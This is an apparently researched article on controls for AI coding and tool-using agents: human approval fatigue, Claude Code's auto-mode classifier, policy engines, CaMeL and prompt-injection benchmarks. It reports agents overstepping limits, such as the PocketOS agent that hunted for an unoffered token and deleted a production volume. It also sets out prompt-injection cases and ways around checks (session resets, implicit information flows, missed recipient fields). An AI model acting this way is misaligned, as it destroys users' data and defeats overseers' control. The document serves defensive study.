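Language models can easily produce reasons for an action, even a wrong one. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) asked three older language models to explain 20 cases each in which a separate agent had taken a demonstrably wrong action. Two of the models each justified the action fluently in 16 cases, and the third did so in 19. Their explanations cited correct figures but defended a mistake. The sample is small, and these models were defending another system's actions, whereas the PocketOS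 agent condemned its own. In both settings, though, the explanations were fluent and gave no sign of whether they were true.

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) offers a closer comparison. In its simulation, models gave a reason for each decision, but the software drew the decision separately, using the model's probabilities, so the reason and the decision could conflict. The researchers then discarded the reason and often had the model write a new one to fit the decision. They call these replacements after-the-fact justifications and warn that a generated reason is not evidence of a model's internal reasoning.

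Parts of the PocketOS reply are still useful because people can check them. Crane could check whether the quoted rule was in the instructions and whether anyone in the conversation had asked for a deletion. The claim about guessing can be only partly checked, because a log of the agent's commands could show that it never looked up which environment the volume belonged to, but not why. To learn more about the cause, an investigator could rebuild the situation with dummy data and run the agent many times, changing one thing at a time. If it deleted the volume in 30 of 100 runs, but in only 2 of 100 when the volume's name contained "production", that would support the explanation that it had confused the environments.

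Tests from before the incident are better evidence about the model than anything it wrote afterwards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reported that the model at times took risky actions in coding without first asking the user. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic as also finding "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" when it used the model internally. The PocketOS agent behaved very similarly when it searched unrelated files for a token that nobody had offered it.

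Anthropic's findings give the misalignment account some support, but only in the sense that the model tended to overstep what users wanted in order to finish a task. Nothing suggests that it was trying to harm PocketOS, and there is no sign of an attacker. The control account explains more of the damage, because the same behaviour would have caused only a ten-minute nuisance if Railway's API had included a delay. Given Anthropic's findings, a company deciding where to store its tokens should assume that a coding agent may find and use any credential on the machine where it runs. After an interruption involving Amazon's Kiro agent, people separated the agent's conduct from its permissions in yet another way.

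## Claude Code and what happens when people approve every action

A confirmation step could have saved PocketOS's database only if a person had read the request before approving it. Figures from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggest that many people approve requests without reading them. Claude Code edits files and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) on a developer's computer. At first, Anthropic had developers approve these actions one at a time. In August 2026, it began having a second model handle most of these approvals by default.

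### Approval one action at a time

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the original default, in which Claude Code asked the user before it wrote any file or ran any shell command. In Anthropic's example, the prompt for running a project's tests shows a short description, the command *npm test* and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can accept, accept and skip the question for similar commands in future, or refuse. The command cannot run until the user answers.

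Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic thinks many users click through by reflex, but also that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. A high approval rate alone does not show how carefully people checked, and the same is true of loan officers who follow a credit score. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approved 99.1% of the real requests it handled and refused 90.3% of the overeager actions in a synthetic test.

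People's settings are better evidence that the prompts were a burden. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

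People also approve for reasons other than trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers review an agent's requests less closely when they watch its output and interrupt as needed. They may be relying on being able to interrupt, but at PocketOS a single request deleted the database within nine seconds.

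Even an attentive user may not be able to judge a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effects on files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what its code will do.

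### Approval of a whole plan

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent reads the project, proposes a set of changes and normally edits nothing until the user accepts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. They evidently read the plans, but the gap exaggerates how much more carefully they check them, because users ask for changes by choosing the option that refuses the plan, "No, keep planning". Many of the rejected plans may have been harmless ones that the user wanted to improve.

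A plan is easier to review because the developer makes one decision, in terms they care about. Someone who cannot understand a long shell command may still have a firm opinion on whether to replace the login system. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, in addition to asking about individual actions.

A plan cannot cover what the agent will do when something unexpected happens. The PocketOS agent decided to delete a volume only after it hit a login problem, so a plan approved beforehand would probably not have included the deletion. Claude Code therefore keeps checking actions after the user accepts a plan. The user can approve each edit or leave the checking to auto mode.

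### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study, with Claude Code asking for permission as usual. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

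The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the model that now reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the results:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
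| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and these testers would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 6 more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it caught (15%). The commands that the classifier missed may also have been harder for people to recognise.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session, and Anthropic does not say how it chose when each tester would see the command. If the testers who got through more prompts were also those who read less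 carefully, fatigue would not explain all of the decline.

With 1,053 testers, chance would move the 13.6% figure by only about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the testers behaved as developers do with their own work. They had no code or customers to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do harm. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The study is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command when it appears among routine ones, though it does not establish that an engineer responsible for a live database would miss 86% of such commands.

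A smaller experiment produced a much higher figure. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who were asked to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. They had advantages the testers lacked: the prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions deserved scrutiny.

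A third group of 35 participants set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the action came up. They blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, a smaller share than the group asked to approve each action individually. Nine in ten of the excessive actions that went ahead did so because the participant approved them when asked.

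### How auto mode works

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Anthropic's *Permission modes* states that, from version 2.1.283, auto mode is the starting mode on every plan and cloud provider for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Claude Code had reached version 2.1.322 by 12 November, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026). Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data, still start in manual mode, as do unattended runs unless the developer chooses otherwise.

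In auto mode, Claude Code takes each proposed action through the following steps:

1. It applies any fixed rules that the user or company has written to allow, refuse or ask about particular actions. It ignores rules broad enough to allow almost any code.
2. It approves actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project's own folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.
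4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the classifier's design as of March. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. A second stage reasons at more length about whatever the first flags, and clears most of the false alarms. Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. They also leave out tool results, which could contain hostile instructions. Without those results, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

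The classifier's rules treat anything the user did not ask for as unauthorised. For example, it should block an agent that hits a login error and starts searching files for other credentials. Anthropic published this example a month before the PocketOS agent did much the same thing. PocketOS was using Cursor, so auto mode was not in place to stop it.

#### Hard denials and the return to manual approval

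Most of the classifier's prohibitions are soft, so the user can lift one by asking for the exact action. A user who says "force-push this branch" permits the agent to overwrite the history of a shared branch of code, but one who says "clean up the repo" does not. Hard denials apply whatever the user says. By default, they cover sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and companies can add their own. To take a denied action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

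Despite the name, a hard denial is a probabilistic control, because companies write these rules in ordinary prose and the classifier has to recognise that an action falls under one. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a separate deny rule, which ordinary code applies before the classifier sees the action. Instructions in the conversation also depend on the classifier. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier should block attempts to publish code, but it finds that instruction by rereading the conversation at every check. In a long session Claude Code may shorten the conversation and drop the message, and the limit can then be lost. Jason Lemkin's code freeze at Replit also existed only as text in a conversation.

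If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. The limit matters because each new attempt is another chance for the classifier to wrongly allow a dangerous action. If it wrongly allowed 11% of dangerous actions and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 30% in three attempts (1 − 0.89^3 ≈ 0.295) and about 90% in 20. In practice, similar attempts would often get the same verdict, so the real chances are probably lower.

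### How often auto mode is wrong

Auto mode replaces one probabilistic check, a person, with another, a classifier. In March, Anthropic measured the complete classifier on ordinary tool calls by its employees, real cases of overeager behaviour, and synthetic attempts to send data out. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested it with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic used the results to improve it, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on requests that deliberately left the target or the risk unclear.

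| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: 52 real overeager actions and 10,000 ordinary calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, April: 253 actions on ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 31.9%, counting only actions that reached the classifier |
| Anthropic, August: the commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | not reported |
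| Apollo Research, August: synthetic attacks after the improvements | 7% | not reported |

The 17% figure represents about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. Ambiguous requests make consent harder to judge, which may help explain why Ji and colleagues found so many more errors. Their 81.0% figure counts every dangerous action in the test, including those that never reached the classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that did reach it. Ji and colleagues note that their result does not contradict Anthropic's, because the tasks were so different. Their test also predates the improvements Anthropic announced in August.

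*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another independent test, compared several approval systems on two sets of coding tasks. When auto mode reviewed the commands, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks in the first set and 62.7% in the second, compared with 19.7% and 71.6% with no approval step. Auto mode wrongly blocked 3.9% of the harmless tasks. Wu and colleagues used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells. Their own system, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace before approving it, reduced the rates of harm to 6.7% and 7.8%.

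Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to normal work than the tester study, but users chose their own mode and may have done so to suit the task. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk in an ordinary session.

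Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test Claude's resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

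Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He points out that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

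### When fewer requests make a reviewer safer

A company can also keep the human reviewer but send that person fewer requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose reliability falls as requests accumulate:

*r*(*l*) = max(*r*_min, 1 − slope × max(0, *l* − *C*))

Here *r*(*l*) is the probability that the reviewer stops a dangerous action in review number *l*. This probability is 1 for the first *C* reviews, then falls by a fixed amount with each further review until it reaches a minimum of *r*_min. With *C* = 25, a slope of 0.02 and *r*_min = 0.2, it is 1 up to the 25th review, 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6 at the 45th, and 0.2 from the 65th onwards.

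Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a day, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them. A filter can decide which actions go to the reviewer and let the rest run. If it sends fewer, the reviewer is more alert, but the filter lets more dangerous actions run without review. The shares in the second column are hypothetical, and the reliability figures follow from Turan's formula:

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Share of dangerous actions included | Reviewer's average reliability | Dangerous actions stopped |
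|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0.56 | 56% |
| 40 | 90% | 0.94 | 85% |
| 10 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |

Sending the reviewer 40 of the 100 actions is safer than sending all of them, even though the filter then misses one in ten dangerous actions. Sending only ten is less safe than sending 40, because the filter then misses half of the dangerous actions.

Turan found the same pattern when he used a language model to filter 125 agent actions that he had labelled by hand. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 57% through. Both figures are high because Turan chose difficult cases. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy sent 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through.

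These results come from a simulation in which Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people. He acknowledges that this assumption produces the finding that too many requests reduce safety. He also calls it optimistic to assume that a fresh reviewer is perfect.

The tester study suggests that Turan's model is very optimistic. Early in a session, the testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands, less than the model's 20% for an exhausted reviewer. After 50 prompts, reliability is still about 0.5 in the model, ten times the testers' 5%. If real reviewers resembled the testers, sending them fewer requests would raise their rate from 5% to 17% at best, and they would still miss most dangerous commands. Fewer prompts did not improve blocking in Yan's experiment. For one of the three groups, an automated filter cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 while still showing participants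 all seven excessive actions. They blocked 53.9% of these actions, compared with 59.6% for people who saw every action. Neither number of prompts would tire Turan's reviewer, so the experiment does not refute the model, but it does suggest that people approve excessive actions for reasons other than fatigue.

### Which decisions still go to a person

OpenAI's automated reviewer can leave users with few requests to answer. Trębacz and colleagues describe an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions within the company, of which 9,280 stayed inside operating-system restrictions and needed no approval. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for the other 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven, and the agent found a safer alternative for four of those seven. That left three requests for the user, few enough to read carefully, but the user never sees a dangerous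 action that the reviewer has wrongly approved. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such a system to provide deterministic guarantees.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that people must stay involved in these decisions. Its survey of 21 agent products in April 2026 found that 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and that none relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. The paper's main argument is that a request often leaves out what a reviewer needs to know. Even a better model cannot tell from "clean up the old files" whether the user still needs last year's accounts. Anthropic found that most of its classifier's misses came from misjudging consent, which supports this point. The argument is weaker as a defence of frequent prompts, because a user who approves without reading does not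 supply the missing information.

Anthropic makes a similar exception for high-stakes work. In March, it wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully, and "not a drop-in replacement" for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. When it announced the new default in August, it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

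A company can enforce that advice for chosen actions with an "ask" rule, which makes Claude Code wait for a person's approval even in auto mode. The company might require approval to publish code but leave routine tests to the classifier. These rules match the text of a command, but the same action can often be written in several ways, so Anthropic suggests a custom script for stricter checks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also recommends reviewing agents' actions afterward, separately from the code they produce. Only 20% of the developers in that study logged or audited their agents' actions.

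## CaMeL, policy engines and rules enforced outside the model

Auto mode uses a second model to check whether an action looks acceptable. A company can instead write rules for what its agent may do and have ordinary code enforce them. One way to do this is with a policy engine, a program outside the model that allows or blocks each proposed tool call. CaMeL, a more complex design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, also tracks where the data in each call came from.

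### How a policy engine checks a call

Suppose a shop wants its refund agent to pay back at most $200, and only for orders that belong to the customer in the conversation. In pseudocode, the rule is:

```
permit refund(order, amount)
    if amount <= 200
    and owner(order) == logged_in_customer
otherwise refuse
```

Maria logs in and reports that her kettle arrived broken. The agent proposes a refund of $45 on order 5512. The engine compares $45 with the limit, looks up the order in the shop's database and finds that it belongs to Maria. Both conditions hold, so the engine passes the call to the payment service.

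Maria then asks for a refund on her brother's order as well, and persuades the model to propose $45 on order 7340. The amount is within the limit, but the database lists another customer as the owner, so the engine blocks the call before it reaches the payment service. Maria's persuasive wording cannot change this decision because the engine doesn't read the conversation. The agent can tell her that her brother has to request the refund himself.

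The rule works only if the engine gets its facts from sources the model cannot change. The customer's identity comes from the login, and the owner of the order comes from the database. If the model supplied the customer's name, Maria could get it to supply her brother's name instead, and the engine would approve the second refund.

### Cedar rules in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS sells a policy engine as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The engine left preview on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Customers write their rules in Cedar, an open-source language AWS developed for such rules. One example in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*, similar to the shop's rule, permits a refund if the caller has logged in with the role "refund-agent" and the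 amount is under $200.

Tool calls reach the engine through a gateway. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway takes the caller's identity and role from the login token, and the tool's name and inputs from the call. Cedar refuses the call unless at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it, the default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975. A company can test its rules in a log-only mode, which records each decision without blocking any calls.

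The second half of the shop's rule is harder to write in Cedar. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, an ordinary rule can refer only to the caller's login details and the tool's inputs. Those inputs include the order number but not the name of the order's owner. The shop could make the refund service check the owner, or use a rule that takes earlier calls into account.

Such rules need Dogwood, an extension of Cedar (InfoQ, 2026). One rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lets an agent transfer money only to an account that a lookup returned in the same session within the past hour. The shop could similarly allow refunds only on orders the agent has looked up, provided the lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders.

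Dogwood can also limit a running total. AWS's example blocks transfers once their total within five minutes reaches 3,000. But the total covers only one session, and the caller chooses the session ID, so starting a new session resets it. AWS warns that session limits are therefore no defence against a determined caller. To enforce a firm daily limit on total refunds, the shop would have to track them somewhere the caller cannot reset, such as the payment service.

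Some conditions in AgentCore rules are not deterministic. Since June 2026, rules can also use AWS's filters for prompt injection and sensitive data (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). Cedar applies a rule exactly, but if the rule depends on a filter that misses an attack, the attack gets through.

The engine also controls only the calls that pass through its gateway. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion request straight to Railway, so the engine would not have received it.

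### The same list in a prompt and in a proxy

A company could instead put the same restrictions in the model's instructions, which takes far less work. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, May 2026) compared the two approaches using a registry of 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe and GitHub, and 200 tasks that tempted an agent to use a tool outside its job. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

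Uppala ran every task under three conditions. In the first, the model could see all the tools and had no guidance about which to use. In the second, it could still see them all, but its instructions listed the permitted tools and forbade the rest. In the third, a proxy (a program that relays messages between the agent and the tools) removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool:

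| Model | No guidance | List in the prompt | List enforced by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design and would be the same for any model. The proxy checks every call again in case the model names a tool it was never shown. The main finding is that all three models sometimes broke an explicit list given in the prompt. Haiku did so in 22% of the tasks in which someone claimed special authority.

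These rates may be higher than a company would see in practice, because all three models are small and the test forced them to choose a tool even when they should have declined. In a second test, Uppala let them decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. Haiku made no tool call in 99% of cases, whether the list was in the prompt or in the proxy. Llama made no call in 13% of cases with the list in the prompt and 29% with the proxy. In the other 71% of proxy cases, it called a permitted tool that could not do the job, which the proxy allows because it blocks only forbidden calls.

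AgentCore hides tools in a similar way. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway works out which tools the rules would always block and leaves them off the list it gives the agent.

### What a check on calls misses

Tool calls that are each permitted can do harm in combination. An agent may need to read confidential files for one task and send web requests for another, but if it reads a file and sends the contents to a stranger, it has leaked the file. EchoLeak combined permitted steps in this way. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested a policy engine on 20 scenarios, some dangerous only as a sequence. The engine judged all 20 correctly with its full set of rules, but did substantially worse without the rules about combinations and about tools behaving differently from their descriptions.

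A rule about the order of an agent's tool calls can block harmless actions. If a company forbids all outside email after an agent has read a confidential file, the agent cannot read a confidential contract and then email a customer about something else. The email is blocked even if it contains nothing from the contract, because the rule depends only on the order of the calls.

A single call can also carry data from the wrong source. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to email a document to Bob, whose address is in meeting notes that an attacker has edited. The call has the same form whether the address is Bob's or the attacker's. A list of approved recipients would block the attacker's address, but it would also stop the assistant from emailing anyone new. The engine needs a record of where the address came from to distinguish one the employee typed from one the assistant found in a file.

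### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

CaMeL keeps that record. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". These capabilities are tags on data, and they serve a similar purpose to Hardy's tokens for Tymshare's compiler.

The design builds on an earlier idea by Simon Willison. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recounts, he proposed in 2023 to divide an assistant between two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. CaMeL adds a program that runs the plan and checks every step:

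1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program one step at a time and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model. This model returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address.
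4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that allows or denies the call. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of CaMeL, explains that the policy receives the tool, its inputs and their tags.

The quarantined model's output never reaches the privileged model, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot change the plan. It can still change a value in the plan, and the tags and policies are meant to guard against that.

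#### An altered address in the meeting notes

In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model might write this program:

```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting")
name    = read(notes, "Which document did Bob ask for?")
address = read(notes, "What is Bob's email address?")
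file    = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

Here *read* means a question to the quarantined model. An attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes with their own. The quarantined model has no way to know this and returns the attacker's address. By the last line, the interpreter holds these values:

| Value | Content | What the interpreter has recorded |
|---|---|---|
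| *name* | "Project plan" | Came from the notes |
| *address* | The attacker's address | Came from the notes |
| *file* | The project plan | The user and Bob may read it |

Suppose the company's policy lets the assistant send a file to anyone who may already read it, but requires the user's approval for anyone else. The attacker's address is not on the file's list of readers, so the interpreter pauses for approval. It would have sent the email to Bob's real address without approval. Willison's two-model design would have sent the file to the attacker, because it did not track where the address came from.

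The same policy stops some other attacks. If the attacker keeps the address but changes the document's name to that of the salary spreadsheet, the interpreter blocks the email because Bob isn't allowed to read that file. But if the attacker names another document that Bob is allowed to read, the email goes out with the wrong attachment. The policy keeps files confidential but doesn't check whether the attachment is the one Bob wanted.

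Legitimate requests can also trigger the question. If nobody has shared the project plan with Bob, the interpreter prompts the user even though Bob's address is correct. The CaMeL paper warns that such questions can lead to approval fatigue.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests agents under prompt injection. It simulates banking, travel booking, Slack messaging and an office workspace. The agent performs ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, while reading data that contains planted hostile instructions. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted.

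In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared defences using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They used CaMeL's published results because they could not fully reproduce them. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a system of the same name, reran CaMeL with its policies turned on and also tested Progent, which checks tool calls and their inputs against rules. The figures for *Kairos* come from one of the three agents in its test.

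| Source | Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| *Kairos* | None | 87.0% | 72.0% | 28.3% |
| *Kairos* | Progent | 82.1% | 70.2% | 5.4% |
| *Kairos* | CaMeL | 40.4% | 37.0% | 0.4% |
| *Kairos* | Kairos | 84.6% | 76.5% | 1.3% |

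*Kairos* and *SecureClaw* (2026) both report that CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but completed far fewer ordinary tasks than an undefended agent. The loss was larger in *SecureClaw*'s test, where none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. Both papers promote rivals to CaMeL, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code for its test, so CaMeL may do better when run by people who know it well.

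Much of the drop in completed tasks seems to come from CaMeL's policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 attempts at the banking tasks with each of two models when policies were on, roughly half as many as with them off.

#### What the policies add

Garby and colleagues also worked out which part of CaMeL stops the attacks. The banking tests combine 16 tasks with nine attacks, making 144 pairs. In 97 of these, the attacker needs a tool the plan would never use, such as a payment tool when the user only wants a summary of recent transactions. Fixing the plan in advance is generally enough to stop these attacks. In the other 47 pairs, the plan already contains the call the attacker needs, so an attack could succeed just by changing a value.

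Even those attacks mostly failed when the policies were off. With one model, CaMeL resisted 138 of 141 with the policies off and all attacks with them on. On this benchmark, the policies stopped a few attacks and roughly halved the number of completed tasks.

They can still be worthwhile for some companies, because the benchmark's attacks are weak. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simple defence of their own, a language model that removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs. It also reduced successful attacks to 0%, while the agent completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks. They concluded that the benchmark needs stronger attacks. An attacker who studies such a filter can look for wording that gets past it, but no wording can add a step to a plan that CaMeL has already fixed. Zhou and Zhang recommend that tests also examine which unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as what the agent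 did.

#### Costs in tokens and time

CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. On AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues found that it needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than lighter defences that filter text or change the prompt.

The overhead can be much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that CaMeL used 1.6 times the input tokens and about 35 times the output tokens on 17 computer-use tasks. Part of the increase may be because the test allowed the defended agent five attempts.

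#### Leaks in the tracking

CaMeL's interpreter is deterministic, but Garby and colleagues found that its tracking can miss a flow of information. Their example involves a secret bank balance and a program that never copies it anywhere. A program along these lines would work:

```
a = True
b = True
if balance > 1000: a = False
if a: b = False
if b: send_email("hello")
```

Suppose the balance is 5,000. The third line sets *a* to false and tags it as secret. The fourth line therefore does nothing, so *b* stays true and untagged. The last line depends only on *b*, which looks public, so the interpreter allows the email. With a balance of 500, *b* becomes false and the program sends no email. Anyone who receives the email learns that the balance is above 1,000.

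A second leak arises because CaMeL does not track the code that reruns a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so a program that keeps retrying could reveal the secret one bit at a time. An attacker cannot easily get such a program into CaMeL, because the privileged model writes programs from the user's request alone. But the examples show that CaMeL guarantees less than its design suggests. Garby and colleagues built an interpreter and used Lean, a proof checker, to prove that its tracking is sound.

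### Filtering what the agent receives

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a different design in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE) gives up tracking inside the agent and instead controls both what the agent sends to a tool and what the tool sends back. The researchers work at the data company Redpanda, and the version they tested is based on the company's production system.

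Suppose an agent has to summarise the open issues in one engineering project, but its credential gives it access to every project. OBPE narrows the query to that project before sending it. It then removes forbidden records and fields and masks secrets before passing the result to the model. The data owner sets the maximum access, which the agent's developer can reduce but not extend.

Millstone and colleagues tested four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. They counted a failure when protected data reached the model, when an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or when a forbidden change went through. Over 3,621 trials, the failure rate fell from 57.6% for agents given only written instructions to 0.2% for agents with OBPE. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%.

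An agent can complete a task and still expose protected data, so the study also measured how often agents finished the permitted work without disclosing any. With OBPE, this share rose by 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). OBPE therefore prevented some useful work, but much of the work agents completed without it had broken the rules.

Some protected information still got out. In four trials, the agent reconstructed an exact value that OBPE had kept from it and included that value in its answer. In another, the agent learned something from the number of rows a query returned. An agent barred from reading salaries, for example, could still work out one person's salary if it were allowed to count the employees who earn more than any figure it names. It would need a series of queries, each of them permitted and none returning the salary itself.

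### Writing the rules and keeping them current

All of these systems need someone to write the rules. The CaMeL paper lists the work of specifying and maintaining policies as a limitation. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has not fully figured out AWS's permission system. He is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about policies.

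A small omission can cause a check to miss a whole category of recipients. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a check on the recipients of messages and payments that looked for inputs with names such as "recipient", "to" and "email". AgentDojo's email tool names these inputs "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check did not cover any of the addresses on an email. It still scored well on the banking tasks, where only 0.5% of attacks succeeded.

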